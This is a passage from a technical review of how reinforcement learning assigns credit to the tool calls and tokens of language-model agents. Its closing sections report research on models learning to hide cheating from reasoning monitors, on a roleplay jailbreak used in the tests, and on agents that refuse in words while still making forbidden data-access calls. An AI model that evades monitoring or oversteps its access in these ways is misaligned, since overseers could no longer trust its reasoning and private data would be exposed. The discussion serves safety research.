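FACTOR sets the value at the start to the baseline $b$ that the attempt's advantage already uses, and the value at the end to 0. Summing the credits adds and subtracts each intermediate value once, so the total is always the advantage of the whole attempt, $\sum_t A^\star_t=G-b$, where $G$ is the attempt's total reward.

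For ALFWorld, the baseline is the average reward of the other attempts in the group. In the flight example with two successes and two failures, it is 2/3 for a failed attempt and 1/3 for a successful one. If half of the attempts succeed from the flight list, its value is 0.5:

| Attempt | Search | Booking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 0.5 − 1/3 = +0.17 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | +0.67 |
| Wrong date | 0.5 − 2/3 = −0.17 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.67 |

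The booking's penalty is now three times the search's, whereas GRPO and GiGPO penalize both equally. The search still gets −0.17 because the calculation uses the baseline instead of the true starting value, which would be 0.5.

The credits add up to the right total even if the value estimates are wrong. If FACTOR put the value of the flight list at 0.1, the search would get −0.57 and the booking −0.1, and the total would still be −0.67. But the split between the calls depends on the value estimates, so the method needs good ones. To train them, it restores two intermediate states from each attempt and lets the agent finish four times from each. These continuations don't enter the policy loss. The credits matched the sign of an independent estimate from 16 continuations 77% of the time early in training and 89% later.

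None of this helps the reasoning, which has its own term in the loss. In that term, every token gets the advantage of the whole attempt, so in the failed attempt the 90 tokens of sound reasoning before the search each get −0.67, four times the search's credit.

### How FACTOR divides credit among tokens

To divide an action's credit, FACTOR uses a copy of the current model as the teacher and shows it the environment's response to the action. Let $\Delta_j$ be the teacher's log-probability for token $j$ minus the student's. In an action of $L$ tokens, the token's share of the credit is

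$$\rho_j=(1-\eta)\frac{1}{L}+\eta\,\text{softmax}_j\big(\text{sign}(A^\star)\,\text{clip}(\Delta_j,-3,3)\big)$$

where the softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The token's coefficient in the loss is $L\rho_jA^\star$, so the average over the action is exactly $A^\star$. The teacher can move credit between tokens but can't change the total or flip the sign for any token.

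Suppose the tool's response lowers the log-probability of each of the date's four tokens by 2 and leaves the other 16 unchanged. With $\eta=0.5$, the date's share of the booking's blame rises from 20% to 42%. FACTOR uses this division only between steps 11 and 49 of 150, while $\eta$ falls from about 0.55 to almost zero. Afterwards, all tokens in an action share its credit equally.

An ordinary booking confirmation could have the opposite effect, because it repeats the date the agent booked. After reading it, the teacher would assign the wrong date a higher probability than the student did, and FACTOR would move some of the blame to other tokens. ALFWorld's responses also repeat parts of successful actions, as in "You pick up the apple from the shelf."

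Ma and colleagues tested whether important tokens get the larger shares of credit. In actions with positive credit, they replaced the quarter of tokens that had the largest shares with random words of the same type and similar frequency. This lowered the return by 13.7 points more than replacing the quarter that had the smallest shares. The gap was still 10.2 points when they compared tokens that were equally probable under the model. But object names and verbs are both important and likely to reappear in the response, so the test doesn't rule out that the teacher is mostly picking out words that are repeated there.

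### What FACTOR's experiments show

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text environment with simple science tasks that can take up to 50 turns. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Average in the loss | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over tokens | SERL | 88.5 | 78.6 | 42.3 |
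| Over tokens | FACTOR | 90.3 | 80.4 | 45.1 |
| Within each action first | SERL | 89.8 | 80.0 | 44.7 |
| Within each action first | FACTOR | 92.0 | 82.4 | 48.9 |

FACTOR's headline gains of 2.2, 2.4 and 4.2 points are the differences between the last two rows. Both rows use the action average, so these gains come from the credit rules. GRPO with the action average scored only 75.4%, 64.3% and 35.5%, so SERL already had most of FACTOR's lead over GRPO. FACTOR also beat SERL with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (by 0.8, 0.9 and 2.7 points) and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (by 2.1, 1.9 and 2.9).

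The difference between the upper and lower halves of the table is the effect of the averaging. Switching to the action average added 1.3 to 2.4 points for SERL and 1.7 to 3.8 for FACTOR. However, a separate table gives 47.3% for a single FACTOR run on ScienceWorld with the token average, and three runs with a mean of 45.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 can't include one that high. The results would be consistent if the token-average runs had used a lower sampling temperature, but then the comparison would change both the temperature and the averaging. In single runs at the same temperature, the action average added 1.5 to 2.0 points for both methods.

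This gain may not come entirely from treating long and short calls equally. The action average also puts actions and reasoning into separate loss terms, which can give actions a much larger share of the loss than of the tokens. If the token-average version pools all the tokens, switching to the action average also compensates for call tokens being scarce.

Ma and colleagues measured the length effect on ALFWorld, where actions of at least 17 tokens had about 1.4 times the weight of actions with up to six tokens. (They give the ratio as 1.35, but that is the weight of the long actions alone.) A ratio of 1.4 is surprisingly low, since the longer actions have at least 2.8 times as many tokens. The effect is presumably larger for tools that take whole files or programs as arguments.

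The ablations separate the credit for actions from its division among tokens:

| Version, with the action average except where noted | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR | 92.0 | 82.4 | 48.9 |
| Same credit for every action | 89.9 | 80.5 | 45.4 |
| Credits shuffled among the actions | 90.8 | 82.5 | 44.9 |
| Credit split equally among tokens | 92.2 | 80.8 | 46.8 |
| SERL's token factors, token average | 92.1 | 81.1 | 47.0 |

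Removing the action credit lowers performance by 2.5 points on average, and removing the division among tokens lowers it by 1.2, so the credit for actions matters about twice as much. On ALFWorld, dividing the credit among tokens doesn't help.

It's less clear that the action credit helps because it goes to the right actions. On WebShop, shuffling the credits among the actions of an attempt doesn't lower the score, although giving all actions the same credit lowers it by 1.9 points. The size of the credits may explain the difference. Equal credit divides the attempt's advantage by the number of actions, so each action in a 20-action attempt gets a twentieth of what GRPO would give it, while shuffled credits keep their original sizes. In a supplementary comparison with one training run, Ma and colleagues used the plain return of the episode as the credit and scored 91.5% on ALFWorld and 47.9%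 on ScienceWorld, recovering more than half of what equal credit lost in the same run. On ScienceWorld, though, shuffling lowers the score by 4 points, so which actions get the credit does seem to matter there.

The experiments use no baseline on ScienceWorld, so a failed attempt has an advantage of 0 and GRPO learns nothing from it. FACTOR still gives credit to the individual actions, for example +0.5 to the correct flight search and −0.5 to the wrong booking. Its largest gain may therefore come partly from learning from failures, which an ordinary group baseline would also allow.

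The last row of the ablation table is some evidence against the idea that the teacher must not change an action's total credit. This version is defined as combining FACTOR's action credit with SERL's unconstrained token factors and the token average. It scored higher in all three environments than FACTOR did with the token average (90.3%, 80.4% and 45.1%).

Differences of a point or less are probably noise, because Ma and colleagues list another version of SERL whose definition matches the baseline, and it scored 0.4 to 0.8 points higher. Some of the WebShop figures also can't be exact. Each run attempted 1,000 instructions once, so every success rate should be a multiple of 0.1%, but single runs are reported at 81.74% and 78.31%. Still, FACTOR beat SERL in all nine comparisons of matching runs, which is reasonable evidence for a gain of a few points.

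With the extra continuations, FACTOR needs 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL, though training takes only 1.25 times as long. When SERL trained longer to match FACTOR's GPU hours, FACTOR still led by 1.6, 1.8 and 3.6 points. With one continuation from one state per attempt, FACTOR needed 1.4 times the interactions and kept a little under half of its gain. The environment must also be able to return to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but not after a real booking.

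### An earlier formula in Pangu-Agent

Counting credit in actions instead of tokens goes back at least to Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2023), in *Pangu-Agent*, who adapted PPO's usual advantage formula. In their example, an agent moves right by writing three tokens, "Move", a space and "Right", and all three should get the same credit. For the token at position $t$, the advantage is

$$A_t=\sum_{n\ge t,\ n\in\bar{\mathcal A}}(\lambda\gamma)^{\sigma(n)-\sigma(t)}\big(r_{\sigma(n)+1}+\gamma V(s_{\sigma(n)+1})-V(s_{\sigma(n)})\big)$$

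where $\bar{\mathcal A}$ contains the position of the last token of every action, and $\sigma$ gives the number of the action that a token belongs to. The term in the large brackets is the same change in value that FACTOR uses. The sum adds up these changes for the current action and all later ones, with a discount of $\lambda\gamma$ per action. Two tokens of the same action have the same $\sigma$, so they get the same advantage however long the action is.

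The flight search is still penalized for the wrong booking, because later changes in value count toward its credit. Suppose the value is 0.5 before and after the search and drops to 0 after the booking. With $\lambda\gamma=0.95$, the booking gets −0.5 and the search gets 0.95 × −0.5, or about −0.48. With $\lambda=0$, the formula reduces to the change in value for one action, and the search gets 0. People usually choose a high $\lambda$ because it relies less on accurate value estimates. Ma and colleagues tested $\lambda=0.95$ in place of their one-step credit, which lowered success by 0.5 points on ALFWorld and 0.7 on ScienceWorld, in one run each.

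The formula equalizes credit within an action but doesn't change the averaging, so a long action can still contribute more terms to the loss. Christianos and colleagues successfully used it to train agents on ALFWorld and on BabyAI, a set of small grid-world tasks, but didn't compare it with ordinary token-level credit.

### Why one value per action may be too coarse

In the wrong booking, 16 of the 20 tokens are correct. If the whole call gets −0.5, training also lowers the probability of the correct tool name and flight number. These tokens get +0.5 in the successful attempts, so the updates roughly cancel over many attempts, but the cancellation is slow and noisy, as it is for the correct search under GRPO. ActFocus has the same problem because its weights only change the size of each token's update.

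Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, using a choice between actions that start with the same words, such as "Walk to", and differ only at the end. Raising the probability of "Walk to kitchen" as a unit doesn't determine how much of the increase goes to "kitchen", the only word that involves a choice.

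Treating every token as a separate step would teach the agent to prefer shorter calls, even when longer ones have exactly the same effect. PPO's value function can estimate the value after each token, but reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards, and here the discount would apply per token. With a discount of 0.95, a reward of 1 at the end of a 20-token booking is worth $0.95^{19}$, or 0.38, at the first token, compared with 0.63 for an equally good 10-token booking. For a 128-token program, it would be worth about 0.15% of its full value.

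Removing the discount altogether isn't a good solution, because it also gives the agent a reason to finish the task in fewer actions. Wen and colleagues instead remove it only within an action. Their method, POAD, trains the value after the first $k$ of an action's $L$ tokens towards

$$V(o_t,a_{1:k})\leftarrow\begin{cases}V(o_t,a_{1:k+1}) & \text{if } k<L\\[2pt] r_t+\gamma V(o_{t+1}) & \text{if } k=L\end{cases}$$

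where $o_t$ is the observation before the action. The value can now change from one token to the next only when a token changes the agent's prospects, and an action's length has no effect on what the agent should prefer. Wen and colleagues prove that the best policy is the same as when the whole action is one step.

In the flight example, suppose the agent writes the booking directly after reading the flight list, without reasoning, and gets the date right half the time. When it gets the date wrong, the value stays at 0.5 through the tool name and flight number, drops to 0 at the token that makes the date wrong, and stays there. In the simplest form of the method, a token's credit is the change in value, so that token gets −0.5 and the other 19 get 0. These sum to the −0.5 that FACTOR gives the booking, but POAD finds the decisive token without a hindsight teacher. To do so, POAD needs a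 value function that is accurate in the middle of a call, which is harder to train than one that only compares states between calls.

This result would change if the agent reasoned before the call. If it writes the wrong date in its reasoning and then copies it into the call, the value drops before the call starts. Accurate token-level credit would penalize the reasoning and barely penalize the call. POAD's experiments don't cover this case, because the model goes straight from the observation to the action.

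### How well POAD works

Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to prepare salads in Overcooked, a small kitchen game, and to do household tasks in VirtualHome. Each state allows about ten actions of 5 to 10 tokens. They compared POAD with TWOSOME, which treats a whole action as one unit, and with the naive token-level version. POAD finished at least as well as TWOSOME, learned faster, and varied less over three training runs. The naive version did worse than POAD, and the gap widened as they lowered its per-token discount factor from 0.95 to 0.5. Removing the discount between actions made both POAD and TWOSOME much worse.

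The difference between POAD and the naive version was larger on data-science tasks, where a CodeLlama model wrote programs of up to 128 tokens. This fits the theory that the distortion grows with the length of the action. Wen and colleagues couldn't run TWOSOME on these tasks because it needs a fixed list of possible actions. The experiment therefore shows that the naive token-level method is harmful on long actions, but not whether good token-level credit beats action-level credit on them, where it should help most.

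They also tested the household agents on variations of a training task, such as heating a pizza instead of pancakes. Averaged over the six variations with published scores, POAD earned a return of 0.74, compared with 0.71 for the naive token-level method and 0.69 for the action-level method, TWOSOME. POAD was best on five of the six, though the paper's text gives the count as seven out of eight. The naive method's slight lead over TWOSOME suggests that finer credit has some benefit of its own.

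### Preferences between nearly identical calls

A training method can also identify the decisive tokens by comparing two calls that differ in only a few places. *TTPA* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) creates such pairs by looking for positions, as the model writes a call, where another token's probability is within a threshold $\epsilon$ of the top token's. Choosing the other token at a few of these positions produces several versions of the call.

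They score each version by its errors: invalid format, the wrong tool, a missing parameter, a wrong parameter name, a wrong type or a wrong value. Each kind of error has its own weight, and the scores for types and values are averages over the parameters. Calls with higher and lower scores then form pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one output to another without a separate reward model. For a better call $a^+$ and a worse call $a^-$ in the same context $c$, the standard DPO loss is

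$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\text{sigmoid}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid c)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is a constant.

The loss compares whole calls but has a token-level effect. If two booking calls are identical up to the date, the log-probabilities of the tokens before the date appear in both terms and cancel. Only the date and the tokens after it affect the update. The method therefore provides a precise signal without a value function or a teacher.

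Like CARL, however, it can miss errors the model makes confidently, because no alternative then comes within $\epsilon$ of the top token. It is better suited to cases where the model assigns similar probabilities to two parameter names.

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,550 pairs. Its average pass rate rose from 46.3% to 86.0% on one part of ToolBench, a benchmark of calls to real web services, and from 51.5% to 83.2% on another. On BFCL, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 87.5% when only one tool was available, but fell from 83.3% to 82.4% when the model had to choose between several.

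These results don't show how much the token-level pairs contribute. The only ablation compares the trained model with the untrained one, and the method also includes new training data. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote that data by working through a series of calls and then inventing a question that requires them. A fair test would train on the same data with pairs of calls sampled in the ordinary way.

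### The token that opens a call

In many formats, the model starts a call with a special opening token, so that token determines whether there is a call. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (Shen, Chen and Mao, 2026) studies what happens when the training signal for this token is missing.

The student, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, was trained by on-policy distillation from two teachers, one specialized in tool calls and the other in direct answers. Each training example went to the teacher for the kind of response it required. To save bandwidth, the teachers returned only their 32 most probable tokens at each position. The loss compared the student with the teacher on those tokens alone, so tokens outside the list got no direct gradient.

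The student learned to call tools too often. After training, it made 91.5% of the required calls, up from 68.5%, but it also called a tool in 14.2% of the cases where it should have answered directly, up from 7.2%.

On 500 prompts that required a direct answer, the teacher's top 32 tokens covered 99.99% of its probability. But they included the opening token on only 0.4% of these prompts, because the teacher assigned so little probability to a call. On the prompts that required a call, the other teacher always ranked the opening token first. Training therefore raised the token's probability on prompts that required a call, but almost never directly lowered it on prompts that required a direct answer. A longer list didn't solve the problem, since even the top 256 tokens included the opening token on only about half of the direct-answer prompts.

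The imbalance wasn't visible in the total divergence. Shen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of example in number of tokens, divergence per token or squared divergence. Yet the 1% of tokens with the largest divergence accounted for 41% of the total.

The student's first choice, whether to call a tool or answer directly, also affects the divergence of the tokens that follow. In replays of 1,500 examples that required a call, the student answered directly in 80, and the divergence per token was 55 times as high in those answers as in the calls. Those 80 prompts might have been harder, so Shen and colleagues took 200 prompts that required a call and 200 that didn't, and forced the student to start either a call or an answer. Starting an answer still raised the divergence by a factor of 27 on the prompts that required a call, while starting a call raised it by a factor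 of 2.7 on the others.

To test whether the missing token caused the excess calls, they added it back to the direct-answer teacher's list with its exact score:

| Training | Unnecessary calls | Required calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Top 32 tokens only | 14.2% | 91.5% |
| Opening token added at the first position | 13.5% | 91.5% |
| Opening token added at every position | 3.7% | 79.1% |

Adding the tool call's opening token to the list at the first position hardly changed the total number of calls, because the student learned to start with ordinary text and make the call later. Adding it at every position removed most of the unnecessary calls, but also many necessary ones. When a different token with a similar probability was added at every position instead, the student still made unnecessary calls in 13.3% of cases, so the opening token itself matters, not just the longer list.

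This is strong evidence against the claim that few tokens mean little signal. A single token can change a whole response, and errors at a few positions can make up a large part of the loss. It also shows that extra weight can't fix every weak signal. The opening token's direct gradient was zero wherever the teacher's list left it out, so a larger weight would have no effect there. In Hao and colleagues' collapsed model, too, a few control tokens caused most of the damage.

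### Limiting the largest token losses

One of the remedies that Shen and colleagues tested lowers the weight of extreme tokens instead of raising it. Their Soft Clamp replaces each token's divergence $d_i$ with

$$d_i'=d_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{d_i}\right),\qquad C=3\times\text{the mean divergence}$$

where training treats $C$ and the $d_i$ in the fraction as constants. If the mean is 0.01 and one token has a divergence of 0.3, its gradient shrinks to a tenth of its original size. Simply capping the loss at $C$ would remove the gradient entirely.

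Soft Clamp reduced unnecessary calls from 14.2% to 9.0%, but the share of required calls that the student made also fell, from 91.5% to 86.5%. Its accuracy in choosing between calling a tool and answering was almost unchanged, at 88.7% with Soft Clamp and 88.6% without. The student called tools less often but was no better at choosing when to call them. Lowering the opening token's score during generation had nearly the same effect and required no further training.

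Soft Clamp can't restore a missing token, so it must work indirectly. The divergences are largest when the student answers directly but the example requires a call. Limiting them probably weakens the training signal to make calls.

Adding the student's own 32 most probable tokens to the teacher's list works better on single decisions. It usually restores the opening token wherever the student is likely to use it, and nobody has to identify that token in advance. Unnecessary calls fell to 7.4%, required calls to 87.0%, and accuracy rose to 89.8%. Each training step took 16% longer. In multi-turn tasks, however, the agent completed 4.1% of dialogues correctly, down from 7.0%, compared with 6.2% for Soft Clamp. An agent that has to make several calls in a row can fail by skipping just one.

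With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which starts its calls with ordinary JSON, the teacher's top 32 tokens never included the opening token on the direct-answer prompts. Soft Clamp reduced unnecessary calls from 28.8% to 22.4%. The combined list reduced them to 11.1%, but it again reduced required calls too. Shen and colleagues didn't repeat the test of adding only the opening token on Llama, so the causal evidence comes only from Qwen.

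A loss that covers only tool calls would supervise the decision whether to call a tool only when the student makes a call. If the student answers directly when it should have called a tool, its response contains no call to score, so neither a larger weight on call tokens nor an average over calls can correct that mistake.

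## What happens to reasoning that is not supervised

A loss that covers only tool calls can still change how the agent reasons, because the same parameters produce both. The calls also depend on the reasoning in the context, and training can strengthen or weaken that dependence. Either change affects oversight as well as accuracy, since developers read an agent's reasoning to find out what it is trying to do.

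### How an update to a call reaches the reasoning

Suppose training takes a small step of size $\eta$ on a call $a$ with advantage $A$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of a reasoning token $y$ in context $c$ changes by

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid c)\approx \eta A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid c)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid c')$$

where $c'$ is the context of the call. The change is zero only if the two gradients are orthogonal, which is unlikely for a date that appears in both the reasoning and the booking. In the Muted Distillation experiments, the gradients for thoughts and actions were nearly orthogonal overall. A step on the actions therefore hardly changes how well the thoughts match the teacher, but it can still change them in other ways, and small changes may add up over many steps.

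Leaving reasoning unsupervised can have good or bad effects. Muted Distillation, which does not train on the thoughts, led to shorter outputs than standard distillation, but ActFocus collapsed when its reasoning tokens contributed no gradient.

### Masked reasoning and unread reasoning

A developer can leave reasoning unsupervised by masking it out of the loss, or by using a reward that ignores what it says. These have different effects. If an agent reads a task $x$, writes a thought $z$ and then makes a call $a$, the gradient of its expected reward is

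$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\big]$$

A mask on the reasoning deletes the first term. A reward for the outcome keeps it, even if nobody ever reads the thought.

Suppose the flight agent checks the date against the customer's request in half of its attempts. It books the right date 90% of the time when it checks and 50% of the time when it doesn't, so it succeeds in 70% of attempts. Under GRPO, reasoning that includes the check gets an average advantage of about +0.44, and reasoning without it gets about −0.44. The agent learns to check more often, even though the reward depends only on the booking.

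When the reasoning is masked, the loss acts directly only on the booking. If the agent settles on 13 November in its reasoning but the customer wants the 12th, training still pushes it to book the 12th. The booking improves, but anyone who reads the reasoning will expect the wrong date. Masking could therefore make the reasoning a worse guide to the agent's actions, even though it never rewards the agent for hiding anything.

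### Side effects of distillation on reasoning and acting

In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how training an agent in one setting changes its behaviour in others. They distilled 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 students, each in one of four settings: mathematics in plain text, mathematics with a Python interpreter, household tasks in ALFWorld, and customer service in τ²-bench, where the agent talks to simulated customers. They then tested every student in all four settings. In the main experiments, the loss covered everything the student wrote.

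Besides success rates, they measured how often the student used a tool, repeated an action, or made a call before it had the information it needed. The table gives some of the results as percentages. The two mathematics columns are for tests with the interpreter available.

| Training | Mathematics, correct | Mathematics, tried a tool | Household tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 70.4 | 12.9 | 41.5 |
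| Mathematics in plain text | 38.0 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 42.5 |
| Mathematics with Python | 52.4 | 73.0 | 40.2 | 51.0 |
| Household tasks | 38.3 | 11.5 | 85.5 | 6.6 |

The student trained on plain-text mathematics had no tools during training, so it could not learn directly from tool results. Yet it mostly stopped using the interpreter when given one. The share of attempts it solved without a tool rose from 2.4% to 30.1%. On a problem about marbles in an urn, the untrained model wrote a program that tried one total after another until two probabilities matched. The trained student derived a formula instead, and both got the right answer.

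The teacher model, as well as the subject of the training, may have affected how often the students used the interpreter. The teachers for plain-text mathematics and household tasks were versions of a 30-billion-parameter model, while the teacher for mathematics with Python had 4 billion parameters. Both students with the larger teacher used the interpreter much less, so they may have picked up that model's way of solving problems.

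Training with Python had useful side effects. On household tasks, the student repeated its previous action 0.7% of the time, down from 4.5%. In retail customer service, it made all the necessary lookups in 67.5% of attempts, up from 54.5%.

Household training had its worst side effect in customer service, where it cut success from 41.5% to 6.6%. In ALFWorld, the household benchmark, the agent takes an action every turn and the environment responds. In τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark, the agent has to choose between writing to the customer and calling a tool. If it does both in one turn, the customer never sees the message. After household training, 94.3% of the turns in which the student asked for something also contained a tool call, compared with under 0.1% before. In one case, it asked for the customer's user ID and immediately looked up an example ID from the tool's description.

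Kong and colleagues had a language model check whether such calls depended on information or permission that the customer hadn't yet given. It found at least one call that did in 55.8% of attempts, up from 0.5% before training, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 118 of 120 sampled calls. The household teacher made this mistake in only 0.4% of attempts, so the student didn't simply copy the teacher's behaviour with customers. Adding customer-service training removed the problem and raised success to 68.9%.

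They also tried leaving some tokens out of the loss during household training. This is the closest they came to testing partial supervision, though they never trained on calls alone. The table shows customer-service results after 20 updates, in percent:

| Tokens that trained the student | Success | Requests with a call in the same turn |
|---|---|---|
| All that it wrote | 11.5 | 97.1 |
| All except the tags around calls | 4.9 | 99.4 |
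| All except whole calls | 3.0 | 99.7 |
| Only those with a positive advantage | 3.6 | 83.5 |
| All except 5% selected using the teacher's history | 29.9 | 24.3 |

Success on household tasks still rose from 14.3% to 79.7% when the loss excluded whole tool calls, and the student learned to call tools without waiting for an answer. Training on the surrounding text was enough to change how the agent acted, but the loss probably still affected the choice to make a call. It included the marker that ends a turn, and making that marker less likely after a message makes a call more likely.

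In the last row, Kong and colleagues compared each token's probability under the teacher before and after the teacher's own reinforcement learning. They left out the 5% of tokens whose log-probability had fallen the most or risen the least. About 98% of these were outside tool calls. They left out 0.3% of the tokens inside calls, but 19% of the tags that open them. This suggests that the habit came mostly from training on the text before a call and on the decision to start one.

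Leaving out these tokens also removes about 40% of the training signal, so the student may have kept more of its old behaviour because it learned less. That is probably not the whole explanation, because a control that removed a similar amount by a different rule scored only 5.9%. The remedy is still partial, since the student remained almost 12 points worse at customer service than before training.

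Another experiment with plain-text mathematics supervised only the first 1,000 positions of each response. The student's use of the interpreter in later tests fell from 71.0% to 21.6%, almost as low as the 18.0% under full supervision. Accuracy rose to 33.1%, compared with 38.1% under full supervision. Supervising the start of a solution can therefore determine much of the agent's approach, but the agent still learns something about carrying out that approach from the later tokens.

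### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

One reason to judge only actions is that judging the written reasoning too could make it a less accurate record of what the model is doing. In work on monitoring models such as o3-mini, OpenAI found that reasoning models often state their intentions in their chain of thought, even when they plan to cheat on a task. Another language model can read the reasoning and flag the cheating. But if training penalizes such thoughts, the model can learn to stop writing them down while still cheating.

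In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include a rule that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

The rule against grading reasoning is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a case in which OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. A limited amount of accidental grading may therefore do little harm, but this case doesn't show how much would be too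 much.

Training still puts some pressure on reasoning that the grader can't see. Suppose a coding agent sometimes cheats on its tests, and the grader penalizes visible cheating in the code. If attempts in which the agent openly plans to cheat produce suspicious-looking code more often, the reasoning in those attempts gets a lower advantage on average, as reasoning without a date check did in the flight example. The agent may then learn to reason more vaguely.

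Masking the reasoning as well would remove this direct pressure. But the reasoning and the answers would still share parameters, so an agent that learns to avoid incriminating words in its answers might also start to avoid them in its reasoning. Masking would also remove the useful part of the same training signal, which taught the flight agent to check dates.

Rewarding only outcomes gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* evaluates 14 models and finds that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mix nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then give coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of their training caused the difference.

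Some evidence suggests that models can't easily disguise their reasoning on purpose. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which more than 13 models had to follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most succeeded less than 10% of the time, though they were much better at following such instructions in their final answers. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduced their control over the chain of thought by more than a factor of ten.

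This is reassuring about a model that decides to fool a monitor, but less so about the effects of training. In the coding example, the agent doesn't need to control its reasoning deliberately, because training makes better-rewarded reasoning more common. Developers have to check for this directly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment.

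### Refusing in words and calling anyway

Safety is another reason to supervise the calls themselves, since a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in text may still carry them out with a tool. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models that were current in February 2026, using simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. In each field, seven scenarios included requests for data that the model wasn't allowed to access, some using tricks such as having it play a character who ignores the rules.

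Each scenario ran with a neutral system prompt, with a reminder to check authorization and privacy rules, and with encouragement to use tools. Fixed rules determined whether a call was forbidden, and text patterns determined whether the final message was a refusal. A refusal counted only if the message didn't reveal the planted personal data. Including legitimate requests as a control, there were 17,420 usable interactions. The table gives percentages for the forbidden requests:

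| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety reminder | Refused but called, neutral prompt | Refused but called, safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 21 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 4 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 7 | 4 |

Every model sometimes refused in its final message after making a forbidden call. With the safety reminder, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of interactions. It was most common for GPT-5.2 when the prompt encouraged tool use, where 211 of 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude under the same prompt.

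Some of these cases are less contradictory than they seem, because the benchmark scores the text only after all the tool calls have finished. A model may have looked up the data, recognized what it was, and then declined to pass it on. Refusing at that point limits the harm from a database query, but it would be too late if the call had cancelled someone's flight.

The mismatch is also a smaller problem than plain compliance. With the neutral prompt, the models made a forbidden call and then repeated personal data in 11–57% of interactions. Claude scored high mostly because it used no tools in 74% of its interactions. When they made at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11–24% of interactions.

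Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training has mostly targeted text, and that models choose their tool calls by a partly separate process. They present this as a hypothesis because they measured only behaviour. Some of their evidence is weak. They argue that safety prompts affect text more readily than calls, but in their own results a safety reminder in the prompt increased the share of interactions without a forbidden call by 15 to 42 points. As evidence that calls don't change, they cite a comparison of runs with and without software that blocks forbidden calls, which doesn't test the effect of prompts. The software didn't detectably reduce attempts, but it did stop some of the data from reaching the user.

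In one example, Claude recognized in its reasoning that the prompt was a manipulation attempt and resolved not to help bypass security, but then tried to read four secret credentials on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. A monitor that looked only for signs of bad intent might have passed this reasoning, while a check on the tool calls would have caught the attempts to read the credentials. The reasoning is still useful because it shows why Claude made the calls, which a developer would need to know to correct the mistake.

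*Mind the GAP* doesn't test whether training on calls would close the gap. Cartagena and Teixeira propose this as future work, with either human raters judging the agent's actions or their fixed rules providing the reward. The rules alone would be a poor reward, because an agent that never uses a tool would get a perfect score. A higher score can also be misleading. Encouraging DeepSeek to use tools raised its share of interactions without a forbidden call from 21% to 50%, mainly because it made fewer calls of every kind.

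Training would therefore also have to reward legitimate calls. Otherwise, it could produce an agent like the self-distilled airline assistant that stopped changing bookings. The rules judge each call separately, so an agent could combine several permitted queries to obtain information it shouldn't have.
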